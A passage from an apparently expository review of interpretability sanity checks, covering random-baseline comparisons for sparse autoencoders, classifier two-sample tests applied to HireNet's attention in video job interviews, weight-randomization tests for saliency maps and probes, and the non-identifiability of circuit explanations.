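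Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely each direction's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the directions were becoming more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. Only the trained model had directions that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well, which the average interpretability score does not show.

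That score was also insensitive to reconstruction quality. Heap and colleagues trained much smaller SAEs on a Pythia model with a billion weights, with only twice as many directions as activations and four directions active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but their interpretability scores stayed about the same.

According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other SAE researchers considered the results valid but partly a product of the automated scoring pipeline. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, makes the related criticism that scores based on written descriptions mix up how interpretable a direction is with how well a language model described it.

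### Meaningless directions or weak metrics?

When a trained SAE and a random baseline get the same score, either the SAE has learned nothing useful or the score can't detect what it has learned. Korznikov and colleagues moved from the first conclusion to the second. In the original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), they wrote that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version reports the same headline scores for real models, but concludes that current metrics cannot confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. It calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

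The revised conclusion fits the evidence better, because trained SAEs do beat random ones on some measures. One is whether a second training run finds the same directions, since two random dictionaries would share practically none. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. About 30 per cent of the directions recurred, far more than chance would produce, but most of the dictionary still depended on the starting weights.

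Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the directions that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But they are not pure noise, because groups of them tend to span the same small subspace of the activation space in every run, even though each run divides it differently.

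Recurrence also depends on how long the SAE trains. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, with limited computing power, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between directions from different runs was still within 1.5 per cent of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training increased the similarity. This fits the early plateau that Korznikov and colleagues saw and suggests that comparisons with random directions should use SAEs trained well past that point.

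Trained SAEs can also beat random directions at editing a known mechanism. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Makelov and colleagues tried to control the circuit a language model uses to identify the recipient in sentences like "John gave a drink to Mary". They changed only a few SAE directions. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

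Chanin's artificial data show how a metric can miss real differences between SAEs. When the task was to detect a single true direction that the SAE had room for, probing with 16 directions was more than 99 per cent accurate for almost every trained SAE. Yet their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing scores tended to rise with similarity, but most were too close to the maximum to rank the SAEs well.

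An SAE that beats random directions may still lose to a simpler method that uses labels. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that ordinary logistic regression outperformed classifiers built on SAE directions, including when training data were scarce or the labels contained errors. He also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that SAEs were worse than prompting at steering a model's behaviour. In that study, SAEs also steered worse than a direction computed by subtracting the average activations of one set of texts from those of another.

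## Can a classifier tell real explanations from random ones?

All the tests so far use a score chosen in advance, such as the fall in a model's output after deleting words. A tester can instead let a classifier find what distinguishes real explanations from random ones. The tester labels real explanations 1 and random ones 0, trains the classifier on some of them, and checks whether it beats guessing on the rest. DFKI's catalogue calls this a "more advanced variant" of the significance check. According to the catalogue, high accuracy is a sign of "statistically meaningful structure" in the explanations, though that structure may have nothing to do with the model.

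### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the use of classifiers for this purpose to a 2003 paper by Jerome Friedman. Applied to explanations, their version has five steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of real and random explanations and label them 1 and 0.
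2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set. This is the test statistic.
5. Compute the probability of an accuracy at least that high under the null hypothesis.

The null hypothesis is that real and random explanations have the same distribution. If so, no classifier can do better than a coin toss on held-out cases, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution.

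Suppose a tester has 500 real and 500 random explanations, trains a classifier on 800 of them and holds out the other 200. The classifier labels 118 of the 200 correctly, or 59 per cent. Guessing by coin toss would get 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the p-value is about 0.007.

The accuracy also serves as an effect size. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 + ε and the held-out set has n cases, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level is approximately:

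power = Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55 per cent would pass 41 per cent of the time with 200 held-out cases and 94 per cent of the time with 1,000. But holding out more cases leaves fewer for training, which may lower the accuracy.

A failed test may only mean that the tester used the wrong classifier. In *The Classification Permutation Test*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016) simulated two groups described by three numbers each. Each number had the same distribution in both groups, but the three were correlated in only one group. Logistic regression could not tell the groups apart from the numbers alone, but it could when it also used the products of pairs of numbers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, could also tell them apart. Since a tester could keep trying classifiers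 until one succeeds, Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov recommend always running both logistic regression and a random forest and reporting both results.

Passing the test shows that the real explanations differ from the random ones, but they could differ by being worse. For example, a classifier could easily recognise attributions that mostly pick function words, as Llama 3.1's gradients did in some of Basu and Chakraborty's film-review sentences.

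### Attention peaks in job interviews

The main example of this approach comes from video job interviews in which candidates record answers to set questions and recruiters watch them later. *Slices of Attention in Asynchronous Video Job Interviews* (Hemamou, Felhi and colleagues, 2019) used recordings of 7,938 candidates for 475 sales positions in France. It counted candidates as "hirable" if recruiters had liked or shortlisted their recordings, and about 45 per cent met this definition.

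They had introduced their neural network in an earlier paper, *HireNet* (2019), as an aid to recruiters. The network processes an interview as a sequence of measurements and gives each moment an attention weight, which sets how much that moment contributes to the prediction. The explanation being tested is the moment with the highest peak in attention.

For this study, Hemamou and colleagues used only the video of the first answer. They used OpenFace software to measure the candidate's head position and facial muscle movements, and averaged the measurements over half-second windows. Because training is partly random, they trained five copies of the network and averaged their attention weights.

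Attention curves are noisy, so the researchers needed a rule for what counts as a peak. They drew random points in time, and were more likely to pick moments with more attention. They then used a clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, to find where the points were densely packed. Only 57 per cent of the test answers had a peak, which left 403. The peaks mostly lasted between half a second and four seconds, and were more common at the beginning and end of an answer.

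From each answer, Hemamou and colleagues took the slice of video with the highest attention peak and four comparison slices of the same length. They drew the comparison slices with probability proportional to 1 minus the attention weight, to get moments of varying importance while avoiding the most important ones. They described each slice by the average of each measurement and its average upward and downward changes, all relative to the rest of the answer. They then tested whether two classifiers, Lasso (a linear method that drops unhelpful features) and a random forest, could tell the attention slices from the comparison slices.

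They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a class's examples that the classifier identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Mean F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Classifier | Mean F1 | F1, attention slices | F1, comparison slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.884 | 0.812 | 0.955 |
| Random forest | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.945 |
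| Coin toss | 0.450 | 0.286 | 0.614 |
| Always "comparison" | 0.444 | 0 | 0.888 |

Plain accuracy would be misleading because there are four comparison slices for every attention slice. Lasso's scores imply an accuracy of about 93 per cent, but always answering "comparison" gives 80 per cent. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (Zhou and Yu, 2026) therefore averages the error rates of the two classes. Lasso missed about 22 per cent of the attention slices and mislabelled about 4 per cent of the comparison slices, an average error of 13 per cent. Always answering "comparison" gives an average error of 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin.

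Mean F1 also shows that the classifier is useless, but the score expected by chance depends on the mix of classes. A coin toss scores 0.45 here and would score 0.50 if the classes were the same size. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) criticises F-scores for this dependence and recommends a permutation test instead.

Imbalance can also make the classifier train poorly. Zhou and Yu show that when one class is much larger, a classifier may favour it, and the test misses real differences. They split the larger class into blocks the size of the smaller one, train a classifier on each block, and combine the p-values. For the interviews, that would mean four balanced comparisons, each with one comparison slice per answer. This would hardly change the conclusion about Lasso, which clearly did not ignore the smaller class, but it could matter for an explanation that seems to fail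 the test.

Hemamou and colleagues call the classifiers' performance "significantly above the random baseline" but give no p-value. A tester could have the classifier pick the most likely attention slice from the five in each answer, then run a binomial test on the 403 picks. A binomial test on all 2,015 test slices would be wrong because slices from the same answer are not independent. Random guessing would be right for about 81 answers, and 95 correct picks would be enough for significance at the 5 per cent level. Lasso recognised about 78 per cent of the attention slices with few false alarms, so it would almost certainly pass.

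Hemamou and colleagues wanted to know whether a peak in HireNet's attention reflects what the candidate was doing at that moment. A peak might reveal little about this, because attention to a moment can also depend on the rest of the answer. The classifiers succeeded using only measurements from the slice, which shows that attention depends largely on what happens in it.

### Recognisable but barely informative

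An explanation can be distinguishable from random ones without helping to predict anything of interest. Hemamou and colleagues tested predictive value separately by training classifiers to predict the hiring decision from a single slice. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hirable candidate above a randomly chosen unhirable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

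| Classifier | Random slices | Attention slices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.545 | 0.554 | 0.009 |
| Lasso | 0.517 | 0.550 | 0.033 |
| Linear SVM | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.025 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 0.528 | 0.537 | 0.009 |

(An SVM, or support vector machine, looks for the widest gap between two classes. The RBF kernel allows the boundary to curve.)

Attention slices did slightly better than random slices with every classifier. The random forest ordered 554 of 1,000 pairs of candidates correctly with attention slices and 545 with random slices. It even did slightly better with random slices than either SVM did with attention slices, so the choice of classifier mattered about as much as the choice of slice.

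Attention had a larger advantage with the two linear classifiers. Hemamou and colleagues explain that a network's attention selects moments useful to that network, and other classifiers may be able to use different ones.

Hemamou and colleagues report that all four differences are significant at the 0.01 level, but their t-tests compare 100 models retrained on resampled training data, which wrongly counts repeated runs as independent evidence. The test candidates stay the same, so the reported margins of 0.003 to 0.005 leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test candidates. With 403 candidates, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the 95 per cent interval for the best result, 0.554, runs from about 0.50 to 0.61.

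The difference between two AUCs is less noisy, because both come from the same candidates. But even at a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.013, which is larger than the random forest's advantage of 0.009. Lasso's advantage of 0.033 may be real, but a tester would need to resample the candidates to find out.

The AUCs are low partly because the task is hard. HireNet itself had a mean F1 of only 0.618 for the hiring decision, where a coin toss would score about 0.50, so we should not expect an explanation of it to predict recruiters' decisions well from two seconds of video.

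Recruiters' decisions are also the wrong target for measuring faithfulness. A slice could determine HireNet's prediction but be irrelevant to the recruiters' decisions, so a faithful explanation could fail this test. Measuring faithfulness would require removing the slice and checking how much HireNet's own output changes.

Another weakness of predicting from selected slices is that the choice of slice can itself reveal the network's decision. For example, a network might put its attention peak at the start of a candidate's answer when it predicts success, and at the end otherwise. A classifier trained on these slices could then predict the decision by telling starts from endings, without any useful information about the candidate's behaviour. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that methods trained to select features can encode predictions in their selections this way, and that an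 evaluation model trained on those selections learns to decode them. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes the same problem for models retrained on inputs with features removed.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes training the evaluation model on features selected at random, independently of the input, so that there is no code to learn. For the interviews, the tester would train the hiring classifier only on random slices, then check whether it predicts better from attention slices than from new random ones.

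A classifier can perfectly separate two sets of explanations even when the model's outputs have the same distribution. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two numbers. In the old data, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The sums are distributed identically, but SHAP attributes more of the output to the second number in the old data and to the first in the new. A classifier could use this difference to tell the two sets of attributions apart without error, although all of them are correct.

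*Multimodal Hierarchical Attention Neural Network* (Hemamou, Guillon and colleagues, 2023), the journal article that DFKI's catalogue cites, presents a later version of the network that can use candidates' words, tone of voice and facial expressions separately or together. Its attention weights also show which questions, and which of the three kinds of data, contribute most to a prediction. The article reports that the network predicts clearly better than existing methods, and it again analyses candidates' behaviour during moments of high attention.

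### Shuffling the labels

The binomial p-value requires independent held-out cases and equal classes. A label permutation test, like the one for RCAV, requires neither if the tester shuffles the labels correctly. Here, the null distribution is the set of classifier accuracies from many shuffles of the labels "real" and "random".

*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two procedures. If the tester keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the held-out labels, the test shows whether that classifier beats chance. If the tester shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier each time, the test shows whether the training procedure can find any difference between the groups. The paper favors retraining because the null hypothesis concerns the two groups rather than a single classifier.

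Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov can measure accuracy on the training data if they retrain the classifier each time they shuffle the labels. A classifier that memorises its training data will score too high, but it will score just as high with shuffled labels, so the p-value remains valid. However, the test can lose all its power. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example will be 100 per cent accurate on its own training data however the labels are shuffled, so it can never produce a significant result.

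The way a tester shuffles the labels can reverse the conclusion. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov compared students who started at two-year and four-year colleges, after matching them on their backgrounds. When they shuffled the labels across all students, the two groups looked more alike than random assignment would make them. But when they shuffled the labels only within matched sets, the classifier told the groups apart better than chance.

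The interview slices also come in sets, with one attention slice and four comparison slices per answer. The tester should therefore shuffle the labels within each answer, by randomly choosing which of its five slices to label "attention".

Shuffling the labels corrects the p-value but does not show why the classifier succeeded. A classifier that relies on a trivial cue will do well with the real labels and badly with the shuffled ones, so the result will be highly significant.

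### What gives the real explanations away?

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to measure the quality of computer-generated photographs by training classifiers to tell generated pictures of bedrooms and faces from real ones. They expected lower accuracy for better generators, but accuracy was nearly perfect for all of them because even the attractive pictures contained a trivial cue, faint checkerboard patterns. They then described each picture with features from a network trained on natural photographs, which let them rank the generators.

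Smoothness can play the same role for heatmaps. If a random heatmap gives each pixel an independent score between 0 and 1, neighbouring pixels differ by 0.33 on average. In a heatmap made of soft blobs, they might differ by 0.02. A rule that labels every heatmap with an average difference below 0.1 "real" would almost never be wrong, and it would be just as accurate if the blobs were in arbitrary places.

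The tester can look for such cues by checking which features the classifier relies on. In the interviews, both classifiers relied most on blinking, stretched lips, a dropped jaw and tightened lips. In attention slices, candidates tended to close their eyes for longer than usual, stretch or tighten their lips, and not drop their jaws. Hemamou and colleagues interpret these as signs of anxiety and pauses in speech.

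Some of these cues may have a simpler explanation. Attention peaks were more common at the beginning and end of answers, when a candidate is more likely to be silent, while the comparison slices could come from anywhere in an answer. Movement towards or away from the camera was another cue, and candidates may well move like this as they start or stop the recording. The random forest also used OpenFace's confidence scores for its measurements, so some peaks may mark moments when the software was losing track of the face.

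To control for position, the tester could cut each comparison slice from one candidate's answer at the same relative point where attention peaked in another's. The comparison slices would then come from the beginning and end of answers as often as the real ones do. If the classifier could still tell the two kinds apart, position alone could not explain its success.

Drawing comparison slices from moments with low attention could make the test even easier, because the real slices are then compared with unusually unimportant moments instead of typical ones. How much easier depends on the scale of the weights. If they add up to 1 over the answer, as attention weights usually do, a 52-second answer in quarter-second steps has an average weight of about 0.005. A moment with ten times that weight would be only about 4 per cent less likely to be drawn than an average one, so the comparison slices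 would be almost uniformly random. If Hemamou and colleagues had first rescaled the weights so that the highest was 1, they would never have drawn the moment with the highest weight.

For heatmaps, baselines that match the structure of the real explanations remove more and more of the cues:

| Random explanation | What could still give the real heatmap away |
|---|---|
| Independent random score for each pixel | Smoothness, spread of scores, position, fit to the picture |
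| Blob of the same size in a random place | Shape, position, fit to the picture |
| Real heatmap of another picture | Fit to the picture |

When the random explanations are real heatmaps swapped between pictures, the classifier needs the picture as well as the heatmap. The real and swapped sets contain the same heatmaps, so a classifier given only heatmaps would do no better than chance, even if the attribution method were perfect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab use the same approach to test whether two variables are related, comparing real pairs with pairs made by shuffling one variable.

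If the classifier can tell matching pairs of pictures and heatmaps from swapped ones, the heatmaps depend on their pictures. This doesn't show that they depend on the model, because an edge detector's output would also pass the test.

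## Does an explanation of a trained network beat one of an untrained network?

To test whether heatmaps depend on the model as well as on the picture, a tester can apply the same explanation method to the trained network and to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the method explains both networks equally well, or produces the same heatmap for both, its output is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

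### What to randomize

The tester can randomize the whole network or only part of it, depending on the claim:

| What the tester randomizes | What stays the same | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture and the input | The effect of training as a whole |
| All weights except the embeddings | The learned vector for each token | What the later layers learned |
| One layer or block of layers | The other learned weights | What that layer or block learned |
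| The activations, by a random rotation | Distances and angles between activations | Whether information lines up with individual neurons |
| The labels in the training data | The inputs and the training procedure | What the network learned from the correct labels |
| Nothing, but the tester uses a copy saved early in training | What the network had learned by then | What it learned later |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends baselines like these and notes that several take no more computation than one run of the network. Shuffling the training labels takes far more, because the tester has to train a new network.

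A baseline that works for one kind of explanation may not work for another. Randomly rotating a layer's activations makes each new "neuron" a mixture of the old ones, so it is a useful baseline for claims about single neurons. It can't test a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives the same score.

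"Shuffled labels" can also mean two things. The tester can shuffle the labels in the network's training data, or keep the trained network and shuffle only the labels that a probe learns to predict. The second is an ordinary permutation test and involves no untrained network.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They used an image classifier trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, one block of layers after another starting at the output, and recomputed the heatmaps each time. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

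Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation heatmaps did not change, no matter how many layers were random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM heatmaps together, also showed no change.

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. After they randomized several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the absolute values of the scores still ranked the pixels in a similar order. But randomization scrambled the signs of the scores, so when the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

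Both methods in effect multiply a gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so they get a score of 0 whatever the gradient is. The digit therefore shows up in the heatmap of any network, though its pixels' scores have random signs if the weights are random.

Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can outline objects in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single small filter that slides over the picture. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's neighbouring positions are active. In a flat region these positions are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern of active positions changes at an edge, so the gradient changes there too.

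In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it matched more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. Gradient heatmaps again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, and the digit remained clearly visible with integrated gradients and gradient × input.

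The label test is harder to interpret than the weight test. A network that memorises digits must still use the digit pixels, because the black background contains nothing to memorise. A faithful heatmap could therefore mark much the same pixels in both networks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports a related objection by Yona and Greenfeld to the tests in general, that some methods appear to fail because of the task rather than because they are insensitive to the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that a method's performance can change greatly with the model and task.

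### Noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues noticed that the weight test disagreed with removal tests. When they replaced parts of photographs with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) found the important regions much better than gradients did on three networks. Yet both did worse than gradients on the weight test. Five of the six authors had helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in defending it, but their main objections are mathematical and do not depend on that interest.

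The first objection concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two pictures are. One of its factors is:

(2 × covariance of the two heatmaps + C) / (variance of the first + variance of the second + C)

C is a small constant. If both heatmaps have a variance of 1 and C is negligible, this factor equals their covariance. Heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of about 0, so they get nearly the lowest possible similarity, which counts as the best result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an unearned advantage.

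The second objection is that randomizing from the output downwards leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the random layers above them can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron has two groups with the same number of inputs, and the inputs in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that, when the weights are random, the smaller inputs have at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to a positive output.

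Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. LRP's heatmaps hardly changed, as faithful heatmaps should when the scores are so similar.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization changes a heatmap, but cannot rank methods by the size of the change. Their removal results don't show that Guided Backpropagation explains what a network has learned. If a network relies on the outlines of objects, a method that always marks outlines will do well on a removal test even if its output doesn't depend on the weights.

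Researchers can also design a method to pass this test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input so that the digit disappears from the heatmap of a network trained on shuffled labels. Binder and colleagues warn that tuning a method to this kind of test may simply select for noise.

### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revises the weight test in two ways that avoid the problem of intact lower layers. One version randomizes the network from the input upwards, and the other compares the trained network only with a fully random one.

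The "smooth" version reduces noise in the heatmaps before measuring their similarity, by averaging the heatmaps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture. This made gradient methods look worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so heatmap noise explains only a small part of the gap.

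The "efficient" version drops similarity altogether. It sorts a heatmap's scores into bins and computes their entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The result is:

rise in complexity = (entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network

Suppose 90 per cent of the scores for the trained network fall into one bin and 10 per cent into another. Their entropy is 0.33. If the scores for the random network split evenly between the two bins, their entropy is 0.69, a rise of about 1.1 relative to the trained network's entropy. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to show a rise, because there is less to explain in a random network.

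Entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. If randomization moved every score to a different pixel, the heatmap would look completely different but its entropy would not rise. A faithful method could therefore fail this version too.

Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods and a random attribution on four combinations of network and dataset. The random attribution ranked lower with the efficient version than with the original test, as it should. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the picture) and one form of LRP sometimes ranked below it, however. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods. No method was best in every case, and the explanations from all ten changed at least somewhat when the weights were random.

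They also measured how reliable the three tests were by disturbing the inputs and networks, both slightly and severely. At least one revised version beat the original in all 16 comparisons, but on ImageNet the lead was never more than about one standard deviation.

DFKI's catalogue describes an opposite check by Kindermans and colleagues. The tester shifts all the input values and adjusts the first layer to cancel the shift. The network then computes exactly what it did before, so any change in the explanation is a fault.

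These tests mostly measure how much a heatmap changes and give no p-value. A tester could get one by making 20 randomized networks, computing a heatmap of the same picture for each of them and for the trained network, and measuring each heatmap's average similarity to the other 20. If the trained network's heatmap has the lowest average, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Pure noise would pass this test only about 5 per cent of the time, because noise heatmaps differ from one another as much as they differ from the trained network's. An edge detector would never pass, because all 21 heatmaps would be identical.

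### A p-value from 100 randomized networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose a test that compares scores instead of heatmaps. The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of randomized networks. The tester applies the explanation method to the trained network and to B randomized ones, and scores each explanation on the network it came from. The Monte Carlo formula then gives a p-value from the number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

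The test's result depends heavily on the choice of score. For attributions, Méloux and colleagues suggest the correlation between the attribution scores and the measured effects of changing the features. But a perfect attribution method would get a perfect correlation on every network, trained or not, so its p-value would be 1. The test is better suited to claims about what a network has learned than about how accurately a method describes it.

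Méloux and colleagues tried it on three claims of the first sort, using linear probes and 100 randomized networks each time:

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | What they randomized | Layers that beat the randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All weights | None |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | All weights | Middle layers only |
| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia, 160 million weights | All weights except the embeddings | The last layers |

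They averaged BERT's activations over each film review, trained a probe for each layer on 1,000 reviews, and tested it on reviews it had not seen. The probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized networks. At the usual 0.05 level, this means that for each layer at least five of the 100 randomized networks did as well as the trained one. The trained network's advantage did grow towards the later layers.

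A random network can do well here because it turns each word into a consistent vector, which is also why SAEs find interpretable directions in random networks. The average of these word vectors roughly indicates which words a review contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" usually means a bad review.

The trained network's accuracy on parts of speech peaked in the middle layers. Its advantage over the randomized networks was much smaller than its advantage over always guessing the most common answer, and it remained significant only in the middle layers. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require a p-value of at most 0.0042, which is impossible to reach with 100 randomized networks, so the middle layers are significant only if each layer is considered separately.

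The third experiment repeats part of a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who looked for signs that language models contain a map of the world. A probe predicts the coordinates of places from the model's internal representations of their names, and R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. Before any layer had processed the names, the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, perhaps because place names can contain fragments typical of a region, such as "San" or "-grad". Random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

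At the last layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomized ones (Z ≈ 25). A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't mean that the layers added much. If the last layer reached an R² of 0.48, for example, its lead over the random layers would be 0.10. That would equal 25 standard deviations only because the randomized networks would vary so little, with a standard deviation of about 0.004.

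Pythia learned its embeddings in training, so the 0.45 also reflects what the model learned. Because the randomized networks kept those embeddings, the experiment tests only whether the later layers contribute anything more.

### Failing the test does not show that information is absent

BERT's early layers do contain information about parts of speech. Méloux and colleagues point out that much of it is available from the words themselves ("the", for instance, is always the same part of speech) and survives a pass through random layers. A probe that does better than guessing shows that the information is there. If the probe also does better on the trained network than on a randomized one, then training made the information easier for the probe to read.

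BERT may also have learned something about sentiment that this probe misses. A linear probe on averaged activations can score well if the network only preserves information about single words, which random layers already do. The networks might differ more on a harder task, such as classifying phrases like "not bad", where the answer depends on how the words combine. Méloux and colleagues say that a property that a linear probe cannot read from the tokens would make a useful contrast.

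The small sample may also hide a moderate advantage for the trained network. Each layer of BERT has 768 activations, and with ten-fold cross-validation each probe trained on 900 reviews. A probe with nearly as many weights as training examples can easily fit noise.

If the sentiment labels were shuffled, the probe would be right about half the time, and both BERT and the randomized networks would beat that baseline. Beating it shows that a network's activations carry information about sentiment, but not that the network learned it.

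Even shuffled labels can be partly predictable. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, used BERT's embeddings to predict the properties that people associate with a word. On one dataset, the score was 0.25 for the real properties, 0.10 for shuffled ones and 0.01 for random noise. They exaggerate when they write that shuffled properties did nearly as well as real ones, since the real score was two and a half times as high. But a tester who compared 0.25 only with the noise score would greatly overestimate how much of it reflects meaning.

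### Several explanations can pass

Méloux and colleagues argue that comparison with randomized networks is only a first step, because several incompatible explanations of the same trained network may all pass. In statistical terms, explanations are non-identifiable when the evidence fits several of them equally well.

Their example is a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The network therefore always outputs X. Someone looking for the circuit responsible might keep some nodes, set the others to 0, and check whether the output is still right:

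| Circuit | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 | X = 0, with A forced to 1 | X = 0, with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On normal inputs, "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all match the full network perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie. More data of the same kind would not help, but forcing single nodes to 1 would, because only "A and B" then matches the network in every column. If the tester can't run that experiment, Méloux and colleagues say the tester should report that either node suffices.

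Here the tester knew which nodes to force. In a large network, where backup pathways may become active only on some inputs, finding the right experiment is an unsolved problem.

Even tiny networks can have an enormous number of rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each did this perfectly alone, and each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number but still left more than one explanation.

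These counts treat the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a different explanation. The difference matters to someone who wants to edit particular neurons, but less to someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses. The algorithm is not always unique either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that matching an algorithm's steps to a network's activations becomes meaningless if the matching rule can be arbitrarily complicated. Allowing only linear rules avoids this problem but assumes that the network stores information linearly.

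Something similar happens in real language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Yavuz then selected 12 neurons per question and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, whose answer in this example is "Simba". This made the model prefer the simpler question's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. But in 17 of those 28 cases, the selected 12 contained two groups with no neurons in common that were each enough to produce this effect, so the selected neurons were not the only explanation.

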